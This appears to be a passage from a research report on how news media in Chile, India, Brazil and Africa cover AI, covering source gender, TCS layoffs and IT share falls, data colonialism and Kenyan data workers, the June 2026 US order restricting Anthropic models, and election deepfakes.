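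Humeres and colleagues studied whom the newspapers present as authorities on AI. They counted pairs of Spanish nouns that mark gender, such as *ingeniera* and *ingeniero* (a female and a male engineer), and found 2.4 times as many masculine forms as feminine ones. Masculine forms accounted for 79% of words for leaders and 75% of words for experts. These figures are probably inflated because Spanish uses masculine nouns for mixed groups. But in a separate count of names, men also made up 81.5% of the 265 people mentioned most.

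The Chilean coverage mentioned Donald Trump (805 times) and Elon Musk (687) most, followed by Gabriel Boric, Chile's president for most of the period (410), and Sam Altman (295). In the 150 articles that the researchers read closely, men usually appeared as founders and strategists, while women appeared as experts on education, ethics and regulation. The most prominent voices were therefore often those of people building AI, and those who discussed how to limit it had less prestige. If this pattern extends to catastrophic risk, Chileans will have heard about it mainly from foreign executives, whose motives they have reason to question.

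The close reading also found that articles about automation treated job losses as a process for which no one was responsible, while articles about deepfakes identified victims and culprits. Humeres and colleagues argue that this difference affects which harms readers think governments can regulate. Journalists could present loss of control over AI as the inevitable result of progress, much as Magalhães and Smit found in *Folha*, or as the result of particular companies' decisions, which a government could forbid.

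These newer data support the older finding that coverage centres on business leaders, at least in Chile. They don't show whether criticism of AI has become more common since 2023, because Humeres and colleagues did not repeat the earlier count of critical issues. No study of the four countries yet covers 2026, so it is unknown how their newspapers treated the warnings from the heads of AI companies in September of that year.

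The Chilean collection would be the easiest place to start filling this gap. Researchers could search its 12,531 articles for terms such as *extinción* and *pérdida de control* (loss of control) and have two people check each match. A project that Chile's research agency is funding may give a broader answer, as it will compare how newspapers in Chile and Spain have portrayed the risks of AI over time. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, a study of Spanish media, names the project in its acknowledgements.

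## News of AI as a threat to jobs

Most news about AI and jobs starts with an undisputed event, such as a layoff, a fall in share prices or a published forecast. The cause is harder to establish, and reporters usually rely on the company involved or an analyst to explain it. Editors then present the story as one of AI replacing workers or of workers needing to retrain. Coverage of India's IT industry in 2025 and 2026 uses both angles and a third, in which the industry profits from AI.

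### The layoffs at Tata Consultancy Services

In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, announced that it would cut about 2% of its 613,069 staff over the year, mostly in middle and senior grades. PTI's *TCS to lay off over 12 000 employees this year* (2025), which the magazine *The Week* published unedited, put the number at 12,261. The article quoted a company statement that listed AI among several plans, alongside new markets and infrastructure. It also reported that TCS faced a "demand contraction" as clients delayed decisions. A reader could reasonably have blamed AI, the economy or both for the cuts.

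Other outlets based their explanations of the cuts on an interview that K Krithivasan, TCS's chief executive, gave to the business site Moneycontrol. Business Today's *TCS to cut 2% workforce by FY26* (2025) attributed the cuts in its headline to "AI disruption and skill mismatch". The next morning, *TCS slashing jobs this year* (Business Today, 2025) used the same interview, but its headline reported Krithivasan's denial that AI was the reason. He had said that AI was changing the skills TCS needed, but that the cuts were "not because of AI giving some 20 percent productivity gains".

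These remarks are compatible. People can lose their jobs to AI because it does their work, changes which skills employers want, or leads clients to demand lower prices. Krithivasan denied only the first of these. He also said that TCS needed fewer programme managers because it had moved away from running projects in long, fixed stages, a reason that had little to do with AI.

His denial is weak evidence, because a company that sells AI services has good reason not to alarm its staff. But the stockbroker Zerodha pointed out in a newsletter that Infosys, Tech Mahindra and HCLTech had made no cuts on that scale. Those companies could use the same AI tools, so something specific to TCS probably mattered too.

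Twelve days after the announcement, Reuters' *India tech giant TCS layoffs herald AI shakeup* (2025) extended the story to the whole industry. It opened with a warning from "experts" that an AI-driven trend could eliminate around half a million jobs in two to three years. The figure came from one person, Gaurav Vasu, founder of the market research firm UnearthInsight, who said that 400,000 to 500,000 people were at risk of layoffs "as their skills don't match client demands". The article gave no method for the estimate, which was more than 30 times the TCS cut and 7–9% of the industry's 5.67 million workers.

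Indian outlets presented this material differently. Deccan Herald ran the Reuters text under the heading "Adapt or perish", while Republic World's *TCS Layoffs Signal AI-Driven Job Shakeup* put the 500,000 jobs in its headline. Each angle suggests a different remedy. CP Gurnani, a former head of Tech Mahindra, told Reuters that "the onus is on the individual to reinvent or re-skill themselves". People who accept this have little reason to ask anything of governments or AI companies. Reuters also quoted a 45-year-old in Kolkata who was losing a job at TCS and said people of that age find it very difficult to get another, a problem that retraining may not solve.

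The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, monitors news for harm caused by AI, and later added the Reuters article to its database. OECD's *TCS Layoffs Signal AI-Driven Job Losses in India's Outsourcing Sector* (2025) classified the layoffs as an AI incident because the article explicitly connected them to AI, although the article also reported the company's different explanation. Anyone who counts such entries to measure AI's effect on jobs is therefore relying partly on journalists' and analysts' judgements about causes.

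### Falls in IT shares

*AI fears wipe out $50b from Indian IT stocks in Feb* (2026), a Reuters story in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Financial Express, linked the February 2026 losses to a new tool from Anthropic. The Free Press Journal, a Mumbai daily, identified the tool as Claude Cowork, an assistant designed to handle complete business workflows.

The reasoning behind the fall is that AI could reduce the revenue of Indian IT companies, which bill many clients by the hour. If an AI tool cuts a project from 1,000 hours to 600 and the hourly rate stays the same, the company earns 40% less from that project. It then has to find more projects, raise its rates or employ fewer people.

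Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and a company's profits can rise while it cuts jobs. Prices also move for several reasons at once. Rediff's *What Caused Nifty IT's 6% Fall On Thu?* (2026) attributed the Nifty IT index's fall of about 6% during trading on February 12 to both fear of AI and fading hopes of an early interest-rate cut in the United States. A headline that names only AI leaves out the other suspected causes.

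Market coverage later overlapped with the debate about catastrophic risk. On September 15, 2026, India's index of IT shares rose by as much as 5.2% after the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. Dugar wrote for Reuters that the executives had acted out of concern about the technology's risks. Business Standard's *Infosys, TCS to HCL Tech* (2026) attributed the rise to their calls in its headline. Until then, the index had been one of the biggest losers from the AI boom, falling about 21% since January.

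In Hindi, Moneycontrol's *IT Stocks Shine* (2026) likewise reported that an appeal by the big AI companies had added more than ₹85,000 crore (850 billion rupees) to the value of Infosys, TCS and HCLTech within minutes of the market's opening. At least some of the Hindi press therefore reported the September warnings, but as a reason to buy shares. The rise in share prices also showed that some Indian investors would gain from slower AI development whether or not they believed that AI could cause a catastrophe.

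The Nifty IT index then rebounded, rising 15.8% between September 30 and October 22, according to EconoTimes' *India’s Nifty IT Index Gains 16% From Sept. 30 Through Oct. 22* (2026). The article cited reports that attributed the rise partly to quarterly results. In mid-October the index was still down about 16% for the year.

### The same companies as winners

Indian outlets also report that AI will help these companies grow, often citing the companies' own executives. At TCS's annual meeting in June 2026, the chairman, N Chandrasekaran, said the company could have as many AI agents as employees within three years. India TV News' *TCS expects AI Agents to match human workforce within 3 years* (2026) repeated the company's message that AI would drive growth and not replace workers. Gulte, a film and politics site, covered the same news under the headline *Big News! TCS Might Replace Humans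 With AI Agents* (Kumar, 2026).

A third headline was closer to what the company had announced. Moneycontrol told Hindi readers that TCS planned no layoffs but would hire more slowly. Reuters noted in 2025 that the industry had historically hired most of India's engineers. Slower hiring could therefore deprive graduates of a likely first job, and layoff figures would not count them.

In July 2026 the news was much more positive than the facts supported. According to *TCS bets on 8,900 AI deployment engineers* (Stanciuc, 2026), TCS planned to convert 1–1.5% of its existing workforce into engineers who help clients adopt AI, but Business Today's *TCS plans up to 8,900 AI jobs as it explores AI acquisitions* (2026) made this sound like a recruitment drive. The range was 5,900 to 8,900 people, which implies a workforce of about 590,000, some 20,000 fewer than a year earlier. The *Free Press Journal*,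 which had covered the February panic, reported in *TCS To Build Team Of Up To 8,900 AI Deployment Engineers* (Free Press Journal) that Krithivasan expected AI to create new business.

Some reporters question the companies' optimism. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) asked whether AI was bringing in new work or replacing older services. Suppose a client used to pay an Indian company $100 million a year for software maintenance, and now pays $50 million for maintenance and $30 million for AI services. The company can announce $30 million in AI revenue even though its income from that client has fallen by a fifth.

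### What the employment figures show

By October 2026 the large IT companies were shrinking, but more slowly than the 2025 forecast might suggest. That month the Malayalam daily Mathrubhumi used figures from the staffing firm Xpheno to report a 3% fall in headcount in 2026, as departures exceeded hires. Its headline mentioned both the staff cuts at leading technology companies and the demand for people with special skills.

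If the whole industry had shrunk by 3%, the loss would be about 170,000 jobs, well below the predicted 400,000 to 500,000 layoffs. The forecast could still come true, because it runs until 2027 or 2028. A fall in headcount can also understate layoffs, because new hires offset them. But *Mathrubhumi* described the departures as lost jobs, and such figures normally include people who resign.

Headlines can also understate a gradual decline in jobs. At a company the size of TCS, a 3% fall in staff is about 18,000 jobs, 50% more than in the layoffs that made news around the world. If most of the fall comes from leaving vacancies unfilled, reporters have no announcement to cover.

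Headlines about call centres conflict even more. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, put employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such falls since 2009. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* cited the Philippines, where the sector nearly doubled to 2 million workers between 2016 and 2025.

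The conflict arises partly because most of the Philippine period came before ChatGPT, so a sector could nearly double over those nine years and still stall at the end. Geography also matters, because Revelio's 5.3% is a worldwide figure and the decline began in rich countries. Fortune, whose reporting the Philippine story relied on, quoted the economist Emma Harrington's suggestion that AI reduces language barriers and so makes it easier to trade labour across borders. Offshore call centres could then gain work that American ones lose.

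AI can also make a service cheap enough that customers use more of it. *Fortune* cited a finding that AI raised workers' hourly productivity by an average of 14%. If the number of calls also rises by 14%, employers need as many workers as before. If calls rise by only 5%, they need about 92% as many (1.05 / 1.14).

Revelio's evidence suggests that demand has not kept up. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to track other office work, but after ChatGPT's launch it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general economic slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this does not prove that AI was the cause. The data also make retraining look less promising. Among former call-centre workers who changed jobs, only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went to other customer service,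 sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

### Why South African outlets reported more economic harm than Indian ones

In the six-country comparison, Allaham and colleagues found socioeconomic and environmental harm in a smaller share of Indian articles than South African ones, which is puzzling given India's exposure to AI. Among articles on AI harm, the shares were 28.9% in India (363 of 1,255) and 44.7% in South Africa (92 of 206). Among all AI articles, they were 7% and 19%. Counting all AI articles raises the ratio of the South African share to the Indian one from 1.5 to about 2.6, because Indian articles mentioned any kind of harm less often.

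These figures cover more than jobs. The category also includes inequality, concentrated power, the devaluation of human creativity, reckless competition between AI developers, weak regulation and environmental damage. A South African article about a data centre's water use would count, for example. The instructions to GPT-4o listed these subcategories separately, but the published results combine them.

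The dates also reduce the amount of Indian coverage in the sample, because the articles end in October 2024, nine months before the TCS layoffs and well before the share falls of 2026. India's IT industry may have been highly exposed to AI throughout, but newspapers tend to report events such as layoffs rather than exposure itself.

The choice of outlets alone could account for much of the gap between South Africa and India. *Daily Maverick* published 148 of the 206 South African articles. If half of those fell into this category, only 18 of the other 58 (31%) would, which is close to the Indian figure. The sample also excludes paywalled articles, which include some of India's business journalism.

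There may still be a real national difference. South Africa's official unemployment rate was above 30% throughout the period, while India's was in single digits, so South African reporters had more reason to ask what any new technology would do to jobs. South African unions are also large and politically influential. Indian IT workers have weaker organisations, although Storyboard18's *TCS layoffs* reported that one employees' group, NITES, had complained to the labour minister about people who had left other jobs for TCS and were still waiting to start. If Indian reporters relied mainly on executives, they may also have described job losses as a need for new skills, which GPT-4o might not have classified as harm.

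Researchers could separate these explanations by checking what each one predicts:

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Broad category | The gap shrinks when they count only articles about jobs |
| Timing | India's share rises in articles from 2025 and 2026 |
| Choice of outlets | The gap shrinks without *Daily Maverick*, or with more business newspapers |
| Unemployment | South African outlets also stress job losses in stories about other technologies |
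| Unions | South African job stories quote union officials more often |
| Business sources | Many Indian articles about AI at work quote only executives and mention no harm |

The first three explanations don't require national attitudes to differ, so they should be ruled out first. The regional figures also give reason for caution. Allaham and colleagues' 27-country study found "societal risks", which include political deception as well as economic harm, in 55.6% of African harm articles and 48.6% of Asian ones. That gap is less than half the size of the one between South Africa and India.

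### Brazil and other African coverage

AI at work was the largest topic in Hernandes and Corsi's main model of Brazilian news coverage. The outlets seem to have treated AI mainly as something to use, with the displacement of workers as a minor theme. The African stories of job losses that Nkoala and colleagues quoted were harsher, but the researchers chose them to illustrate pessimism, so the two studies cannot show whether the Brazilian or African press worried more about unemployment.

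Attitudes vary within both Latin America and Africa. On Argentine news sites, the most common fear was that AI would replace workers, while African articles about AI in journalism seldom mentioned that journalists might lose their jobs. African reporters have also covered work that AI creates, such as paid data labelling, where complaints are more often about low pay and foreign control than about unemployment.

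## Foreign dependency, data colonialism and resource extraction in AI news

On June 12, 2026, the United States government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone. Within days, commentators in India, Brazil and Senegal were warning about reliance on American AI. Earlier news coverage in Brazil had said little about foreign control, and researchers do not appear to have studied the question in India or Senegal. Stories did appear about low-paid data workers and data centres that use scarce water, but foreign newsrooms or local residents often brought them to light.

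### Data colonialism, extractivism and dependency

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed the thesis of data colonialism. In *Data colonialism* (2018), they argued that companies take data from daily life much as colonial powers took land and minerals. A company first gets people to do more things in ways that leave a digital record, such as travelling with a map app. It then treats the record as a raw material that is free to whoever collects it, and sells products made from it, sometimes to the same people. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, quoted their description of this as "an emerging social order, specifically for the appropriation of human life". Couldry and Mejias (2022) differ from other critics of companies that profit from personal data by placing the practice within the centuries-old relationship between colonialism and capitalism.

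The main objection to the idea of data colonialism is that colonial rule meant conquest, slavery and mass death, while people who use a free app get something in return. Copying a person's data also leaves the original in place, unlike seizing a farm. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing the role of colonialism in the world economy, not its violence. But their thesis applies to Californians as well as Kenyans, so it does not by itself explain why Kenyans should see AI as a foreign problem.

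The Uruguayan ecologist Eduardo Gudynas uses "extractivism" to mean removing natural resources in large volumes, mainly for export with little processing. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), the researcher Kate Crawford described AI as an extractive industry that consumes minerals, energy and cheap labour. This broader use can stretch the idea too far. Most lithium goes into batteries, and a data centre in Santiago that uses local water may also serve Chilean customers. A reporter who calls the data centre extractive needs to show who benefits from it.

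Technological dependency means relying on foreign models, chips and cloud computing. The idea has roots in Latin American dependency theory, which argued that decisions in rich economies shape what poorer ones can do. A supplier that can raise prices or cut off access creates this problem even if it takes nothing from the country. Every country relies on foreign technology, and American AI companies themselves use chips made in Taiwan, so the practical question is how easily a country could switch suppliers.

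A policy can solve one of these problems and leave the others. If an Indian company trained a national model on people's posts without their permission, India would depend less on the United States, but a company would still be profiting from their data, and the servers would still need water and electricity.

### How often newspapers use these ideas

Hernandes and Corsi studied 3,560 Brazilian articles from 2023 and 2024 and found only brief discussion of digital colonialism, mostly as a worry that Brazilian companies were lagging behind foreign competitors. That worry is closer to dependency than to data colonialism, and its obvious remedy is to help Brazilian companies catch up. People who object to companies taking personal data would want limits on Brazilian companies too.

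The articles mentioned racism only 52 times, so at most 1.5% of them used the word, though a search for "racism" misses articles that describe the same problem as bias or discrimination. Most of the 52 mentions concerned election rules that listed racist content among the material platforms must remove. Surveillance also got little attention, although a count in April 2024 found 209 projects using facial recognition in Brazilian policing and public security. Racism and surveillance are among the topics where a Brazilian reporter could most easily show AI reproducing older forms of domination.

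Hernandes and Corsi also take the frequent mentions of American companies as a sign that digital colonialism exists and that the media fail to notice it. The mentions show whose activities make news, but not whether journalists accept or question the companies' power. A newspaper that investigated Google every week would also mention it often.

No other content analysis from these regions appears to have counted all three ideas. Allaham and colleagues, for instance, used categories too broad to separate them.

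African opinion pages discuss dependency more directly. In *The illusion of African AI sovereignty*, a *Mail & Guardian* article, Moloto (2026) began with a draft AI policy, published by South Africa's government in April 2026, that contained academic references AI had made up. Moloto then discussed research on why foreign vendors supply 80–90% of Africa's cloud services, and a warning from Geci Karuri-Sebina, a governance scholar in Johannesburg, that African leaders are sleepwalking into technological subjugation. The cloud figure measures how much Africa buys from abroad, but not how hard it would be to change supplier.

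### Data workers in Kenya

The American magazine *Time* broke the best-known story about African AI labour in January 2023, when Billy Perrigo reported that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic. OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Nairobi, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that software could learn to recognise them. *Time* found that the labellers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama gave a higher range for wages and said the fee also covered its other costs. Workers told Perrigo that the texts had left them mentally scarred.

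In 2018 the BBC had published a more hopeful story about the same employer. It reported that Sama workers in Nairobi who labelled images for self-driving cars earned about $9 a day, compared with about $2 in the informal jobs many had done before. The labellers in the *Time* story probably earned more than $9 for a full day's work. The BBC told a story of development by comparing pay at Sama with other local work, while *Time* told one of extraction by comparing it with what OpenAI paid and describing the harm to the workers.

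Kenyan journalists then had local court cases to cover. Perrigo had exposed the working conditions of Facebook's content moderators at Sama in 2022. One of them, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in Nairobi, and other moderators brought a separate case. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear claims against Meta.

These stories fit extractivism better than dependency, since the foreign companies rely on Kenyan labour. The companies still have more power, because they can move a contract to another country more easily than the workers can find similar jobs. *Time*'s story was also about AI safety in the everyday sense, because Kenyans suffered harm while making a chatbot less harmful to its users, most of whom lived elsewhere.

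### Water and power for data centres

Chile's best-known data-centre dispute began when residents read the public environmental filing for a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago. They found that cooling could use 169 litres of water a second, or about 14.6 million litres a day if it ran constantly at that rate. The residents were already campaigning in 2019, during a long drought and well before most of the international coverage. In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the project's approval, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

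In Brazil, Reuters reported in April 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was considering a large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. The report was mainly about investment. Intercept Brasil then pointed out that Caucaia, the city where it would be built, had repeatedly declared drought emergencies. Intercept Brasil began as an offshoot of an American news site, so the division between foreign and local outlets is not always clear. In Mexico, reporting on data centres in the dry state of Querétaro came in 2024 from Context, a site run by the London-based Thomson Reuters Foundation.

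Studies that search for "artificial intelligence" probably miss some of this coverage, because stories about data centres may not use the term. Google's plan for Cerrillos predates ChatGPT, and the data centre in Ceará is for ByteDance, which is known mainly for TikTok. Complaints about extraction are sometimes aimed at non-American companies, such as ByteDance.

### Calls for Indian models

India's campaign for its own models began partly out of national pride. In June 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told an audience in New Delhi that it was hopeless for a small Indian team to compete with his company in training the largest models. CP Gurnani, then head of Tech Mahindra, publicly accepted the challenge. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, the Indian government promised a domestic one within about ten months. Both episodes suited the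 development frame common in Indian newspapers, because the main question in each was whether India could catch up.

The American order in June 2026 added the danger of losing access. The next day, the Indian business daily BusinessLine reported that technology leaders saw no direct impact yet but wanted Indian organisations to treat the order as a wake-up call, according to ChinaTechNews' summary of the article, *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI* (2026). In *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, Stan (2026) described proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to embrace open-source models. In *The Anthropic Suspension*, published on the Indian edition of International Business Times, Singh (2026), a major general, called the shutdown a clarifying moment for AI sovereignty.

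*Govt To Double Down on Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar, *Free Press Journal*, June 15) summarised an *Economic Times* report that India's government was working on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. The government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in the country's AI strategy, and the think tank's recommendations could lead to a larger IndiaAI Mission or a new programme. The mission already had more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. The strategy also included more data centres, to keep processing in India.

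Local data centres would not have prevented the June shutdown. *The new meaning of digital sovereignty in Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) notes that African debates about digital sovereignty have often focused on where data is stored and who has authority over it. Anthropic already serves Indian customers from Amazon's data centres in India, according to *Explained* (Lakshmi T, *The Pioneer*, 2026). This can keep an Indian bank's data in the country, but American companies still control the model and own the cloud.

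Two weeks after the order, the United States promised India continued access, according to the Indian government. Seth (2026) reported the promise in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*, published in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. The news came as Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, admitted new members. The promise makes another cut-off less likely, but Indian access still depends on American goodwill.

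### The June withdrawal in the news

The US order to block foreign access to two Anthropic models came only three days after the company released one of them, Fable 5, to the public. The order also applied to the more restricted Mythos 5 and covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately block only foreigners. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate.

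American officials gave a safety reason for the export controls. *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, quoted David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks said that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and that the controls were meant to make Anthropic fix it. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor and that other models had similar weaknesses. Indian readers could therefore see both sides of the dispute within two days.

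Outlets in Africa and Latin America chose different angles. In Senegal, Mohamet (2026) wrote in *Fable 5 et Mythos 5* on June 13 that access to the most strategic AI could now depend on nationality, and called this a signal that Africa could no longer ignore. The same day, *Claude Fable 5 interdit* (Senecal, 2026), on the French-language site Africa Presse, said the United States was restraining its own AI out of fear for cybersecurity. *Anthropic suspende a nivel global sus modelos de IA*, by 24horas of the Chilean broadcaster TVN, combined the two angles, linking the shutdown to technological sovereignty and mentioning the models' potential for civilian and military use.

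Brazilian coverage was just as mixed. In *Casa Branca proíbe uso de nova IA da Anthropic por estrangeiros*, a column for the science magazine *Superinteressante*, Garattoni (2026) emphasised that the jailbreak could help people carry out cyberattacks and said that Amazon engineers had reportedly discovered it. In *Governo dos EUA restringe acesso a modelos avançados de IA*, Brunelli (2026) told accountants that the order had revived debate about companies' dependence on technology. The Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil went further, accusing Washington in the headline of *Mídia* (2026) of using AI for global influence "under the pretext of security". The article drew on an Italian magazine.

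The Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas reported the US order in *Anthropic suspende acesso a dois modelos de IA por ordem dos EUA* (2026), a short AFP story with no Brazilian angle. Five days later, on June 17, it published its own opinion article, *A IA como arma de Estado* (2026), which warned about American power and compared leadership in computing to the nuclear monopoly of the last century. The comparison was about one country's dominance and did not suggest that AI might destroy humanity.

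On July 1 the South African site TechCentral reported the end of the shutdown in an agency story, *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs* (2026). The headline made the outcome sound like an American retreat, but the summary below it said that Anthropic had agreed to work closely with Washington on safety.

These articles help explain why a shutdown suits the dependency frame. It has a date, a foreign government that ordered it and local customers who lose a service. The danger behind this one, by contrast, was technical, and readers could not judge whether the jailbreak was serious. The articles do not show which angle was most common in any country.

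The use of American export controls also influenced the story. These controls restrict what foreigners may receive, even if they live in the United States. An order based on them treats foreign access as the problem, even when officials say they are worried about a flaw in the model. Calling a model too dangerous for foreigners but acceptable for Americans looks like discrimination to a reader in Dakar. The safety explanation would have been easier to believe if the order had restricted everyone equally.

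Some of these concerns predate the order. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026), published by the African technology site TechCabal the day before the order, reported that AI had been a central topic at a summit of African leaders in Nairobi in May. Companies can also restrict access without a government order. *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026), a newsletter essay, described how people in the Democratic Republic of Congo needed a workaround to use Claude until September 2026. The government credited its own outreach to Anthropic for the new access, but neither side explained what had changed.

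### The appeal of Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models offer one way to reduce this dependence. A company in Mumbai can download the weights, which are the numbers that make a model work, and run the model on its own servers, where neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch it off remotely. But the company still needs chips and may depend on the Chinese developer for better versions.

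Lakshmi T wrote that some companies and developers moved to cheaper Chinese models during the shutdown of almost three weeks. The AI start-up Lindy moved all the work it had been using Claude for to DeepSeek, and Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. This is weak evidence about India, because Lindy is an American company and OpenRouter has customers in many countries. But it gave *The Pioneer*'s readers a practical reason to consider Chinese models when the American ones had become unreliable.

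The same feature of open weights makes dangerous AI harder to control. If a developer discovers that its model can help people build a biological weapon, it can withdraw the model if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A newspaper that covers only dependency will present this as protection against foreign pressure, while one that covers only catastrophic risk will present it as a permanent loss of control.

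### Concentrated power and catastrophic risk

Concern about dependency overlaps with concern about catastrophic risk because both involve the power of a few foreign companies. If one of these companies lost control of a powerful AI system, people in Brazil could suffer without having had a say in how the company built or tested it. People who oppose foreign dependence and people who fear extinction could both want independent inspectors inside these companies.

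*Folha de S. Paulo* came close to connecting catastrophic AI risk with foreign dependence. *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026), its own reporting from São Paulo and Cancún, said that authorities in seven Latin American countries were having difficulty getting access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which was known for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. AI agents had recently caused a series of intrusions. The article added that countries' digital defences depend on agreements with specialised companies that are now under close American supervision. It covered the danger and the dependence together, though a cyberattack need not be catastrophic in the strict sense.

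Worries about foreign dependency and worries about catastrophe lead to different remedies on who should have AI. In *Acesso à IA é a nova expressão da soberania mundial*, published in the Brazilian newspaper *Gazeta do Povo*, Degaut and Cademartori (2026) wrote that AI is taking on a role comparable to that of energy in the Industrial Revolution. On that view, a country without access falls behind, so the remedy is more access or a national model. Someone worried about catastrophe may want fewer organisations to build the most powerful systems, and may support withdrawing a model that proves unsafe.

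The conflict is smaller for the models most countries can realistically build. An Indian model for farmers that works in Tamil and Marathi but is much less capable than the best American models would add little to the risk of losing control of AI. It would also do little to replace those models in advanced software work or cyber defence. If India tried to match the leading companies, it could gain more independence, but the danger could also be greater because another developer would be racing to build systems that nobody yet knows how to control reliably.

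## Election deepfakes in Indian, Latin American and African news

Deepfakes are the AI danger that newsrooms in India, Latin America and Africa can most easily report for themselves, because the politicians, police and judges involved are local. It is unclear how common the fakes are. The best study of what Indians forward on WhatsApp found AI-made images or video in only about 1% of viral messages, but its data are from 2023 and AI tools have improved greatly since. In Brazil, fact-checkers recorded hundreds of deepfakes during the 2026 campaign but did not measure what share of political content was deepfaked.

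### Why deepfakes suit news routines

A newsroom can report a deepfake story in an afternoon. The clip appeared on a particular day, and its victim is usually a well-known person who wants to comment. The outlet can show the clip and quote a fact-checker on what is wrong with it. The police, a court or an election commission then has to respond, which gives reporters a second story. A reporter in Lucknow or Recife has almost none of this material when covering a warning that people may lose control of frontier AI.

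In late April 2024, during India's general election, social media users shared a doctored video in which Amit Shah, the home minister, seemed to promise to abolish job and education quotas for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Fact-checkers found the original, a 2023 speech about ending quotas for Muslims in the state of Telangana. Delhi police opened a case after the home ministry complained, and in early May they arrested a social media organiser from the opposition Congress party. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told a rally that opponents were using AI to distort what leaders said.

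The clip was made with ordinary video editing. BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* discusses it as a cheapfake, a fake that needs only simple tools. Reporters, police and politicians responded much as they would have to a deepfake, so a count of news stories about "deepfakes" may include many fakes made without AI.

Fact-checks often fail to reach the people who saw the fake. Kiran Garimella, a researcher who studies WhatsApp in India, told BusinessWorld that fact-checkers had already examined 40% of the viral content people were forwarding, and that it kept spreading because nobody moderates the app. A newspaper story about a deepfake may therefore mostly reach people who never received the fake.

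Brazilian coverage also followed official events. Two of the four busiest days for AI news in Hernandes and Corsi's sample were February 27 and 28, 2024, when Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) issued rules on AI in campaigns. Coverage of fake images in general was less local. Most of the articles on that topic that Hernandes and Corsi read closely came from the BBC World Service.

### Cases in India, Argentina, Mexico and Africa

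Deepfakes circulated during India's 2024 election. The actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh complained to the police about fake videos in which they seemed to criticise Modi or his government. But politicians also used the technology openly. In Tamil Nadu, the ruling party showed audiences an avatar of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI in Indian and Taiwanese politics, found relatively few deepfakes, although people trying to defend elections had expected them to be the main use of AI. Some Indian candidates had authorised AI portrayals of themselves.

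In May 2024, India's Election Commission told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. Before the Bihar state election in late 2025, it also told them to label AI-made content. Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal voted in the spring of 2026. Months earlier, the Assam branch of Modi's party, the BJP, had posted an AI video that imagined Muslims taking over the state if the party lost. Critics objected to the video's message about Muslims more than to deception, since viewers could see that it was imaginary. Nobody appears to have published a count of AI-made content from the 2026 state elections.

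Supporters of both main candidates in Argentina's 2023 presidential election used AI images to glorify their own side and mock the other. The best-known Argentine deepfake appeared on the eve of the Buenos Aires city election in May 2025. In the video, former president Mauricio Macri seemed to withdraw his party's leading candidate and support a rival. The city's electoral court ordered the social network X to remove it only hours before voting began.

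During Mexico's 2024 campaign, criminals used fake videos of Claudia Sheinbaum, the leading presidential candidate, to promote investment scams. A newspaper could file a story about these scams under politics or crime, and a researcher could code it as disinformation or fraud. In South Africa the same year, former president Jacob Zuma's daughter shared a fake video online of Donald Trump endorsing her father's new party, uMkhonto weSizwe.

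In an early case in Nigeria, a fake recording spread days before the 2023 presidential election. In it, the candidate Atiku Abubakar seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The electoral commission created an AI division in 2025 ahead of the 2027 elections, partly to deal with disinformation. Kenya also votes in 2027, and events there show how a government might abuse concern about fakes. In December 2024 several young Kenyans disappeared after posting satirical images of President William Ruto, some of them made with AI. Human rights groups blamed the security services, which denied involvement.

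Rules differ widely between countries. Artigo 19 (2026), the Brazilian branch of a free-expression group, called Latin American regulation of AI in elections fragmented, uneven and at an early stage, and criticised some responses as punitive and short-term. Brazil's rules are the most detailed of those described here.

### Brazil's rules and the 2026 campaign

The TSE could act quickly because it writes the rules for each election, while bills on AI were stuck in Congress. In February 2024, ahead of that year's municipal elections, the TSE required campaigns to label AI-made content and banned deepfakes. The ban, as quoted in a later TSE decision (2026), covers any synthetic audio or video that creates or alters the voice or image of a living, dead or fictitious person in order to help or harm a candidacy, even if the person has agreed. In Brazil, a party could not have used the Karunanidhi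 avatar in its campaign advertising.

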